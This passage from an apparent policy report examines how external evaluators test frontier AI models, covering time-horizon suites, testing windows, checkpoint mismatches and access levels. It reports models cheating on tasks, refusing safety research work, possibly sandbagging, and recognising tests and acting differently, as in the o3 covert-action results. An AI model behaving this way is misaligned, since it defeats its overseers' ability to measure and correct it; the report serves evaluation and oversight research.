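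METR saw early that its suite was reaching this point. When it introduced the current tasks on 29 January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that relatively few of them were beyond the newest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. A value above 16 hours is evidence of a long horizon, but it isn't reliable enough to rank two models or calculate a growth rate.

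Working faster doesn't help once a model is above the ceiling of what the tasks can measure. METR could finish every run and check in a week and still have no horizon it could defend. It would have to wait until somebody built harder tasks, which in this case took 196 days, from the May warning to the update of 20 November.

Testing models on harder tasks takes time because people have to do the tasks too. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. It would also take a skilled programmer four working weeks, and Lee doubts that many would leave their jobs to do it. If the attempt fails, METR can't use it to set the task's length.

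Changing suites can also delay results for models that are already waiting. METR published horizons for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on 3 and 4 February 2026, within a week of introducing the January suite, although both models had come out the previous year. It had probably held them back for the new tasks. When several results appear together just after a change of suite, the cause may be the same. METR also has to rerun older models to keep the trend line comparable. In January, METR (2026) skipped some because they needed major changes to their scaffold, and others because they had been far from the frontier at release.

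### The November 2026 task suite

Besides longer tasks, the November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they fell short of human performance. Such tasks cover some of what the old suite missed, but they can lengthen an evaluation because people have to score some of them. Software can score most of the older tasks, but METR's researchers had to score the models' designs for new evaluations themselves.

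The horizon is only as accurate as the length METR assigns to each new task. When METR has no successful timed attempts by people, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with help from an expert. METR found that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. A task estimated at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160. Most of the longer tasks in METR's original suite had no timed attempts, and many of the new ones probably don't either, because timing people is expensive.

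METR's usual confidence intervals leave this error out because they treat each task's length as exact. Some tasks are among the longest in a suite because someone overestimated their length, so the longest estimates tend to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

Longer tasks should still narrow the intervals for models that were too capable for the old suite, because failures on those tasks limit the upper end. How much they help depends on how often a given model fails them. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week, as Faisal reports second-hand, METR needs tasks well over 40 hours long to measure it properly.

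Kinniment and colleagues devote one appendix to difficulty estimation and human baselines, and another to diagnostics for the time horizon. Anyone who quotes a time horizon from the new suite should check how many tasks near that length people have completed under timed conditions, and should report the interval with the figure.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also recommends reading horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as suites add longer tasks. He analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes but is close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are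 tenfold increases. A new suite could contain similar flat stretches among its longer tasks, and a quick headline number would not show them.

### Speed and reliability

The correction of March 2026 shows what can go wrong when a figure comes out before its method has had enough scrutiny. METR's program was supposed to maximise log L, but it maximised

10 · log L − β²

where β is the slope of the curve. The extra term penalises steep slopes, so it made every curve a little too flat. For a strong model, whose 50% point lies near the end of the suite, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. For weak models, the effect tends to go the other way. METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February, at about 14.5 hours by Becker's recollection, and cut it to about 12 hours on 3 March.

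For 11 days, people quoted a time horizon for Opus 4.6 that was about a fifth too high. The Indian Express describes AI companies competing over these scores and Wall Street investors studying the chart. But the mistake was in METR's general method and also affected earlier models, so another week or two of work on the model might not have exposed it.

The correction is also modest compared with the effect of other defensible choices. METR tried several on Opus 4.6:

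| Treatment of the data | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Before the correction | about 14.5 hours |
| Standard method, corrected | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task length | 5 h 20 min |

Surprisingly, giving the model better scores in the third row shortens its horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper. METR warns against relying on the adjusted figures, which come from adding more noise to the task lengths and extrapolating back to zero noise. All six figures lie within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours.

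These changes all lower the estimate, but others raise it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for people who tried a task and failed, which suggests that some tasks are longer than METR assumes. This raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A rough early figure is therefore much more useful for checking whether the trend continues than for deciding which of two similar models is better. In its note, METR similarly argues that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

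Publishing provisional figures quickly makes the most sense when the remaining work would change the result by less than the frontier will advance in the meantime. If the best time horizon doubles every 120 days, it grows by about 8% in two weeks. Spending those two weeks refining the statistics is hard to justify if the uncertainty interval already spans a factor of ten. Cutting the number of runs would save little time, since they take about a day, and most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

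Skipping the check for cheating would be a mistake. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 24 times as large if cheating counts as success rather than failure, a difference equal to about 18 months of progress at the same doubling time. An evaluator who published the raw scores and corrected them two weeks later would have left readers far worse informed than one who published nothing.

On trend, the frontier would have advanced by a factor of about 3.1 in the 196 days between METR's warning and its November update. An interim lower bound is useful when the wait for a new task suite is that long, and METR gave one for Mythos Preview when it put the horizon at "at least" 16 hours. To be useful, a provisional figure needs a label that stays with it when others quote it. It should also be published with the checkpoint, scaffold and task suite used, and the number of flagged runs that people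 have reviewed.

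## Testing before release: how much time evaluators get

An evaluator can publish a result on release day only if the developer gave it access to the model beforehand. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations, both suggest at least 20 business days for testing. Most publicly documented testing periods are about a week long.

### Documented access windows

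Days of access are counted from when an evaluator can first use a model, but days of testing include only those the evaluator spends working on it. In 2024, Google gave outside groups a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". Some groups tested it full time, and others spent one to three days a week on it. Over four weeks, a full-time group would get 20 days of testing and a part-time group between 4 and 12.

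miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists the periods that developers and evaluators have made public. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the list, with human spot checks, and miclchen advises readers to check the original documents. In the table below, the AISI and Apollo entries for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's system card for that model, and the Claude Opus 5.5 entry comes from METR's summary. The rest rely on miclchen's quotations. The last column counts weekdays in the testing period, or in the access period if the length of testing is not public.

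| Model | Public release | Evaluator | Access | Testing | Business days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | METR | From 3 Sep | Until 9 Sep (6 days) | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | METR | Not public | Mostly within one week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days | Not public | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 Apr 2025 | METR | Not public | Three weeks | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | METR | From 10 Jul | Three weeks | 15 |
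| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | AISI | From 22 Sep | Less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 Nov 2025 | METR | From 4 Nov | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | AISI | Not public | 8 days from 13 Nov | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least 2 to 3 days | 5 at most |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | AISI | Not public | 3 working days | 3 |
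| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | CAISI | One week | Not public | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | Apollo | From 24 Jan | Preliminary only | Not public |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio | Not public | 2 to 9 Apr (8 days) | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 Sep 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Not public | 10 |

The median of the last column is 5 business days, a quarter of the suggested minimum, and no testing period reached 20.

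GPT-5 came closest. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July and shared preliminary results with OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the release. There were exactly 20 weekdays between first access and release, but METR's evaluation took three weeks, and miclchen notes that it is unclear whether METR kept its access until the release.

METR wrote that it evaluated o3 and o4-mini in three weeks, while OpenAI's system card gives 15 days. OpenAI may have counted only business days, since three weeks contain 15 of them. A table of evaluation times should record whether each source uses calendar or business days, because "8 days" and "8 business days" differ by at least a weekend.

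Older records include much longer testing periods, but these are hard to compare with the ones above. When GPT-4o launched in May 2024, OpenAI's red-teamers, people who try to provoke harmful or unwanted behaviour, had been testing successive versions of it for about two and a half months. OpenAI did not state how long any one red-teamer had access.

The table may not be representative, because many evaluators never publish how long they had. METR (2026), for instance, gives no dates for its access to GPT-5.6 Sol. There is also no METR window to add for models released in autumn 2026 after Claude Opus 5.5, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The newest model evaluation in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is of Opus 5.5. The newer models' system cards may report the windows given to other evaluators.

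### The 20-business-day standard

According to miclchen's quotations, the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1 describes the same period as often necessary to complete the stages of an evaluation when a system is substantially new. Both allow exceptions, but only AEF-1's wording ties the period to how new the system is. A developer could therefore give evaluators less time for a minor upgrade of a familiar model without departing from AEF-1.

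Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for the longer window in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can use existing prompts and public benchmarks to find obvious problems and get a rough idea of a model's abilities. But evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build software around the model or repeat tests that failed, which makes them more likely to miss a dangerous ability altogether. More time also lets them repeat measurements and helps them avoid overstating a danger because a test was faulty.

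These are good reasons to prefer four weeks to one, but they don't show that 20 days is better than 15 or 30. The right length depends on how new the model is, how much of the test suite is ready and how many people the evaluator can assign. Charnock and colleagues assume that staffing stays the same, so a longer window always means more hours of expert work.

An evaluator could also add people, but that only helps with work they can share. A simple way to write this is

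T = S + P/n

where T is the total time in days, S is the time taken by steps that must follow one another, P is the number of person-days of work that people can divide between them, and n is the number of people. Take an invented evaluation with S = 8 and P = 24. Two people need 8 + 24/2 = 20 days. Four people need 14 days, and it takes twelve to finish in 10. No number of people can do it in 3 days, because staff can't review runs that haven't finished or repeat a test before finding out that it failed.

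### What fits into 3, 10 and 20 days

The schedule below is an invented plan for one capability evaluation by a small team. A time-horizon evaluation usually takes METR one to two weeks, which is a rough check on the 10-day column.

| Work | 20 days | 10 days | 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the model and check the access | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Elicitation: try prompts, tools and scaffolds | 4 | 2 | – |
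| Build or adapt tests for new abilities | 4 | – | – |
| Run the tests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Review runs for cheating and broken tasks | 3 | 2 | ½ |
| Repeat failed runs and check a later checkpoint | 3 | 1 | – |
| Analyse the results and test other assumptions | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| Write up and discuss with the developer | 2 | 2 | ½ |

Cutting an evaluation from 20 days to 10 leaves no time to develop new tests. The evaluator can still measure what its existing suite covers, but it may miss an ability that no earlier model had. The team also has half as long for elicitation, so it has to settle for the first scaffold that works reasonably well.

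METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows what a team with a ready suite can do in two weeks. METR read through many failed runs and found seven tasks with problems, such as unclear instructions or a need for tools the model didn't have. Leaving these tasks out raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, and METR expected that removing other spurious failures would raise it somewhat further. METR also tried other scaffolds to see whether they would improve the result, but infrastructure problems kept it from running them on exactly the same tasks, so it published the comparison as preliminary. None of this changed METR's conclusion about risk, because the uncertainty interval already ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

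METR used its 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5 to consider both the model's likely effect on AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already dramatically sped up that research while the company was developing the model. Its five tasks included a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that tests a kind of reasoning software can't easily check. Five tasks are far too few for METR's usual success curve, but they can provide evidence about a narrow question.

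METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to establish whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies, or whether the model had particular alignment properties (roughly, whether its goals and behaviour are what its developer intended). Anthropic reports that external testing agreed with its own finding that the model is far from able to replace the company's researchers. That agreement concerns only AI research, so assessing biological or cyber risks requires other tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also names Frontier Design as an outside tester.

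Ten days is easier to defend for Opus 5.5 than for a completely new model. Opus 5.5 is an upgrade of Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic puts its AI research abilities at or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1, so an evaluator can concentrate on what has changed. But an outside evaluation should also check the developer's view that a model is only a small step forward.

With only 3 days, the team skips elicitation and repeat runs and uses whatever settings worked for the previous model. If the new model needs different settings, the score will be too low and the team won't have time to find out why. The team has half a day to review runs, which is enough to look at a sample.

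AISI's test of Claude Opus 4.6 took 3 working days and still produced specific findings, because AISI had a test suite ready and could compare the model with two predecessors. AISI tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research when working inside a developer, and found no case of sabotage. It also found that the model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its summary for the system card, AISI cautioned that it had tried a limited number of sabotage scenarios and had not tested other routes to harm.

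How much a finding of "no cases" rules out depends on the number of runs. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the approximate 95% upper limit

p ≈ 3/n

Zero cases in 300 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs 30,000 runs with no cases. Extra days allow more runs, but the limit applies outside the test only if the model behaves the same way there, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently.

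### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday, 24 January 2026, and another the following Monday. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, eight business days after the second checkpoint. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter than the gap between the dates.

In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote that it thought it was being evaluated. Good behaviour is weak evidence when the model might be behaving well because it suspects a test. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much more without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, and decided to give no formal assessment. In a summary that Apollo co-wrote, Anthropic's system card states that the testing should not count as evidence for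 or against the model's alignment.

AISI saw the same model mention being evaluated much less often than Apollo did. Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3% of AISI's interactions, compared with about 11% for its two predecessors, but it was better than they were at recognising tests when AISI asked directly. It correctly picked out the evaluation from a pair of conversations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. It recognised an evaluation shown on its own 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% and 15%. A model can therefore become better at recognising tests while mentioning them less. Apollo used different tests and possibly different checkpoints, which may explain why it saw more of these remarks.

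More time would have helped Apollo only if it had used that time to build more realistic tests or to find out how the model's suspicion affected its behaviour. Another two weeks of the same tests would have produced more transcripts with the same problem. It is unclear whether 20 business days would have been enough.

The problem was still unresolved after the release. In its 12 March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened the results of Anthropic's own alignment assessment. METR also noted some minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be others. It recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe caused by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible.

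A list of evaluations should therefore record Apollo's work as "tested, no assessment", because listing Apollo among the model's external testers without that note would suggest that the model had passed. Apollo gave readers less information by declining to issue a formal report, but it also avoided giving them confidence that its tests could not support.

### When the tested checkpoint is not the released model

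Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so outside testers may have to work with an earlier checkpoint. METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5, and AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6. But OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol before release, so developers can sometimes avoid this mismatch.

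A released model may score higher or lower than an early checkpoint. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Opus 4.6 during training and found that some did better on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while others did better on cyber or autonomy tests. Its assessment of dangerous capabilities used the highest score from any checkpoint, which is cautious but can overstate what the released model can do. An outside evaluator with only one checkpoint can't do this.

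A longer testing window can widen the gap between the version tested and the version released. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly during the 20 business days before release. Evaluators who start early have more time but test a version further from the final one. If they wait for the final version, they may get only a few days.

To work around this, AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy" model that is available earlier and is similar enough to the one the developer will release. In the 20-day schedule above, the team could spend 17 days building and debugging its tests on the proxy, then use the last 3 to repeat the most important ones on the final version. Those 3 days would be much more useful than they would be to a team that had never seen the model.

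The difficulty is deciding what counts as similar enough, which AISI described as an open scientific question. One possible check is to run some of the same tests on both versions and compare the success rates. If each version makes n independent attempts and succeeds at a rate of about p, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is

± 1.96 · √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With a success rate of p = 50% and 100 attempts per version, the margin is about 14 percentage points. A model could improve from 50% to 60% without the check clearly detecting it. With 1,000 attempts per version, the margin falls to about 4 points. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, so an analysis of real results should compare the two versions task by task.

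Even a precise match between the proxy's scores and the final model's covers only the abilities that the shared tests measure. Late training may leave a model's programming skills unchanged but affect what it refuses to do or how often it misbehaves. Evaluators should repeat tests of refusals, safeguards and misaligned behaviour on the final version even if its capability scores match the proxy's. If the scores differ by more than the margin agreed beforehand, evaluators need to repeat the full evaluation or limit their conclusions to the proxy.

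AISI did a version of this check for Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for both its main test snapshot and the final model. The system card includes this statement but not the size of the comparison, so readers can't tell how small a difference AISI could have detected.

A report on an early checkpoint should give:

- the name or date of the checkpoint, and whether the developer regards it as final
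- the kinds of training and the changes to safeguards that followed, as far as the developer will disclose them
- which results the evaluator repeated on the released model, with the number of attempts and the difference in scores
- who judged the two versions to be similar, since a developer's assurance is weaker evidence than an outside test.

If none of this is available, the headline should name the checkpoint, because that is all the evaluator tested. For example, it should read "An early checkpoint of model X failed the task" instead of "Model X failed the task."

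### Developers' reasons for short windows

The main commercial argument for short evaluations is that a developer that holds a finished model for another two weeks loses sales, and a rival may launch first. Charnock and colleagues accept that long evaluations may delay releases, and they list making deadlines easier to meet as one benefit of short ones.

But outside testing can take place while the developer's staff are using the model. Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its staff 42 days before the limited release. That period contains 30 weekdays, so an evaluator who started at the same time could have had 20 business days without delaying the release. The evaluator would have started with an early version, so the proxy method would help. One proposal is to give METR access to a model as soon as ten people at the developer have it. Testing during internal use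 would work less well for models that are released soon after staff first use them. A rule that applied to all developers would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting, since rivals would have to wait too.

Time pressure affects developers' own tests as well. Anthropic disclosed that its staff relied heavily on Opus 4.6 to debug the systems evaluating it and to analyse the results, because they were short of time. Anthropic didn't think this posed a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but warned that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure it, and that rushed teams may accept code they don't fully understand. These are reasons to want an outside check, but they also suggest that the final weeks before a release are a poor time to ask a developer's evaluation staff for help.

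Supporting an external evaluation takes staff time at the developer. Someone has to set up accounts, keep an unreleased model running reliably, answer technical questions and check that the evaluator's access works. In an early collaboration between METR and Anthropic, keeping the model available was difficult because Anthropic was rebuilding its deployment systems, and both organisations kept changing their contact people. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to manage the evaluation, and that both sides follow a common standard so that they don't have to renegotiate the terms for every model. Much of the work is in the set-up, so extending a working arrangement from 5 days to 20 should take far less than four times the work.

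The risk of leaks depends more on what evaluators can see than on how many days they have. An evaluator who sends requests to a model on the developer's servers has no more access to its weights on day 20 than on day 3, though a longer window means that outsiders know about an unannounced product for longer. Evaluators may also learn trade secrets or ways around a model's safeguards, and those who work with several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the information they need, using confidentiality agreements, recording who used which files, and making accounts expire automatically.

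Developers can also argue that outsiders are slow and worse at getting a model to show its full ability. An evaluator who gets a week will often do worse than the people who trained the model, because they know it better, but more time and a briefing from the developer would reduce that disadvantage. The developer's own software can also perform worse than the evaluator's on a given test. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the estimated time horizon was below an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes using METR's own scaffold. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for different kinds of work from the tasks in METR's suite.

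## What evaluators are allowed to use, and how it changes the result

A customer's account is enough to measure how a model behaves as a product. To find out what the model could do without its safeguards, or why it behaves as it does, an evaluator needs access that only the developer can grant. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time. They sort methods of model access by depth:

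| Depth | What the evaluator can use |
|---|---|
| None before release | The commercial product, once it is public |
| Black-box | Queries before release; checkpoints from different points in training; a helpful-only version; raw reasoning text; a switch for the input and output classifiers |
| Grey-box | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over sampling; log-probabilities and logits; a view of input embeddings and activations; the classifiers' responses |
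| White-box | Full access to activations, gradients and logits, including the ability to change them; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; direct testing of the classifiers |

A helpful-only version lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Classifiers are separate programs that screen prompts and answers, so a model can still refuse after the developer switches them off. Fine-tuning is further training, and a loss function defines what that training rewards. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to each candidate for the next token, and log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities calculated from those scores. Embeddings are numbers that represent the input inside the model. Gradients show how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output.

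Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) draw the boundaries differently. Their report for the British defence think tank RUSI, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, places raw reasoning text with the grey-box methods. An evaluation report should therefore list the methods used, because readers can't tell from "grey-box access" alone what the evaluator could see.

### Why limited access usually lowers a score

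Refusals make a model look less capable. If a model would succeed at a rate p but refuses a random share r of attempts, and the evaluator counts refusals as failures, then

observed success rate = (1 − r) · p

With a 20% refusal rate, a model that could complete 50% of tasks scores 40%. The effect on a time horizon can be larger. If a hypothetical model has a true 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a curve of slope k = 1, refusing 20% of attempts lowers its observed 50% horizon to about 84 minutes. If it refuses half or more, its observed success rate never reaches 50%, so no 50% horizon can be measured.

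AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 refused safety research tasks 60% of the time. At that rate, an evaluator measuring research skill could have recorded at most 40% success. Testing a helpful-only version removes most of the error from refusals, but its score measures what someone could do after defeating the safeguards. Testing both versions shows how much the safeguards reduce the danger.

Token limits lower scores because a run that reaches its limit counts as a failure even if the model was close to finishing. The effect is largest on long tasks, which determine the time horizons of the strongest models. An evaluator can check for it by raising the limit on a sample of tasks. If the success rate is still rising at the highest limit the evaluator can use, the result is a lower bound on the model's capability.

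Query limits mainly add uncertainty, because they leave the evaluator with fewer attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares developers' practices, based partly on their answers to a survey. Google reported higher query limits for outside testers than for customers, and the Chinese developer Z.ai reported no limits.

Weak elicitation can make a model look much less capable than it is. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with two scaffolds, the time horizon with its own scaffold was at least 2.7 times the horizon with OpenAI's, a difference equal to nearly six months of progress at a 120-day doubling time. Charnock and colleagues describe how refusals and query limits can also distort results, but they give no comparable measurements, so their work doesn't support a standard correction for either.

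Some gaps in access make a model look more capable than it is. If evaluators know nothing about the training data, they may mistake memorised answers for skill. Without the raw reasoning text, they are more likely to miss cheating and count it as success.

### What reasoning text, token probabilities and fine-tuning add

Raw reasoning text helps an evaluator tell whether a model couldn't do a task, refused to do it, or deliberately did it badly (sandbagging). The text helps only while it is readable and reflects how the model reached its answer. The IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers ensure models' reasoning stays readable to humans.

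Token probabilities make some rare outputs much easier to measure. The probability that a model writes a particular text y after a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, or in logarithms:

log P(y | x) = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

If a forbidden answer has five tokens, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.001. An evaluator who can only sample answers would need about 1,000 attempts on average to see this one, while an evaluator who can get the model's token probabilities for a given text can calculate the 0.001 without sampling.

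Log-probabilities let an evaluator calculate the probability of one exact wording, but a model can express the same harmful plan in many ways. If the model reasons before answering, the answer's probability also depends on the reasoning, so the evaluator still has to sample many reasoning texts. Charnock and colleagues suggest that log-probabilities could partly make up for a short testing period because they give more precise results from fewer samples. This benefit is greatest for short answers and much smaller for tasks that take hours.

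Fine-tuning gives a better upper estimate of what a model can do because it can remove refusals and bring out abilities that prompts miss. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 recommends allowing it wherever users can fine-tune the model themselves. The main weakness of fine-tuning is that the extra training may teach the model something new. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the test tasks and their solutions out of the training data, and by giving a weaker model the same training for comparison.

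### Information and the three access levels

Charnock and colleagues grade four types of information by how much the developer discloses. "Dual-use" data can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

| Type of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded sources and topics; dual-use topics included; intended behaviour; areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training | Proportion of dual-use data; estimate of how much got past the filters; prevalence by language and medium | Detailed composition; methods of collecting, filtering and generating data; controlled searches of the datasets |
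| Deployment | System prompt; tools and permissions | Non-public connections to tools and data; sampling settings | Design of the agent scaffold, including how it filters outside sources |
| Developer's own tests | Brief assurances about results, conflicts between them and elicitation | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports, red-teaming transcripts, analyses of the safeguards and usage policies |
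| Safeguards | List of safeguards, known weaknesses and types of incident tracked | Filters' error rates, thresholds and architecture | Direct access to classifiers; safety datasets; rules on staff access |

Information can change how an evaluator interprets a failure. The system prompt may contain an instruction that explains why a model won't answer a question. The developer's test results can show whether an outsider's score is suspiciously low, but a brief assurance about those results is less useful. OpenAI told METR that METR's findings on GPT-5 did not contradict OpenAI's own results, but that statement doesn't show how close the two sets of results were.

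Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | All the black-box methods | Mostly minimal, plus details of how the safety filters work and perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Adds tool connections, sampling settings and detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
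| AL3 | Adds full access to activations, gradients, logits and classifiers, and custom loss functions | Adds dataset contents, scaffold design, full internal reports, filter thresholds, safety datasets and staff access rules | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, especially when the release decision depends on the result |

They think developers could offer AL2 today, but they describe AL3 as experimental. Their list for AL2 omits logits and activations, although their taxonomy counts viewing them as grey-box access, so an evaluator who needs either should request it explicitly. Hurel and colleagues use the same level names but put raw reasoning text and system prompts at AL2 instead of AL1.

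These levels are also easy to confuse with the four AI Assurance Levels that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes for audits of whole companies. AAL-1 to AAL-4 describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and the top two levels as not yet feasible.

### Two evaluations on this scale

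METR lists what OpenAI gave it for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Future of Life Institute reports the deepest access and the longest continuous access that Google gave any outside tester of Gemini 2.5 Pro, though these may have gone to different testers.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by METR | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested by unnamed organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Preview 05-06 |
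| Safeguards | Apparently reduced in the "railfree" version | Filters off |
| Raw reasoning | Yes | Not listed |
| Fine-tuning, log-probabilities or activations | Not listed | None |
| Information | Guide to OpenAI's Codex scaffold; updated answers to a risk questionnaire | Not listed |
| Time | Not public | More than three weeks, five at most |
| Nearest level | AL1 for model access | Below AL1 for model access |

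METR's model access included nearly everything in AL1, assuming that "railfree" means roughly the same as helpful-only. Judging whether the whole evaluation reached AL1 would require knowing how long METR had access and all the information OpenAI shared. Google's testers may have had the 20 business days that AL1 requires, but Google did not report giving anyone a helpful-only version.

Neither evaluation reached AL2, though developers have provided parts of that access elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic let AISI and CAISI test several versions of their safety classifiers, with access to classifier scores, documented weaknesses and details of the safeguards' architecture. This access helped the institutes find weaknesses in the safeguards, but it wouldn't improve their estimates of a model's programming ability.

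### Apollo's case for white-box access

A model may recognise a test and behave better without saying so, which is harder to detect from its output than a refusal. Apollo Research's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 were hard to interpret even though the model often wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that evaluators should now assume such awareness is always present and affects every black-box result.

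The argument concerns loss of control, especially through deception. A model that can deceive people and recognise tests could behave well until its release. Evaluators can check its reasoning text for signs that it recognises a test, but some models recognise tests without mentioning it there, and safety training may make them better at hiding it. Apollo argues that training can't suppress signs of this recognition in a model's activations as easily as in its text.

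Apollo wants outside evaluators to have, at minimum, access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and intermediate activations. If a developer steers a model's activations to make it less aware of being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to get an equivalent method. More generally, it wants them to have the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

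Apollo cites these results:

| Model and method | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, with reasoning about being tested removed | Covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% | Editing the reasoning text |
| o3, with such reasoning inserted | Covert actions fell from 24.5% to 18.6% | Editing the reasoning text |
| Claude Mythos Preview, with activations analysed for signs of awareness | 6.5% unwritten awareness, compared with 0.8% written | Reading activations |
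| An Anthropic model, with activations turned into written explanations | Signs of awareness 16% of the time, though the model never mentioned it | Reading activations |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, with awareness suppressed | Some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour | Changing activations |

The o3 experiment gives the clearest measurement of how awareness of being tested affects behaviour. Covert actions became 1.8 times as common when the researchers removed the model's reasoning about tests, and about a quarter less common when they inserted it. The experiment needed only editing access to the reasoning text, which a developer could offer without exposing activations or weights. The result therefore supports giving evaluators deeper access than they usually get, but it doesn't show that they need white-box access.

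The activation results show that reading the text can miss most signs of awareness, but they don't show how much the awareness changed the behaviour. A simple model puts a limit on the possible error. Suppose a model recognises a share q of test runs, misbehaves at rate a in those runs, and misbehaves at rate b in the rest. The evaluator sees

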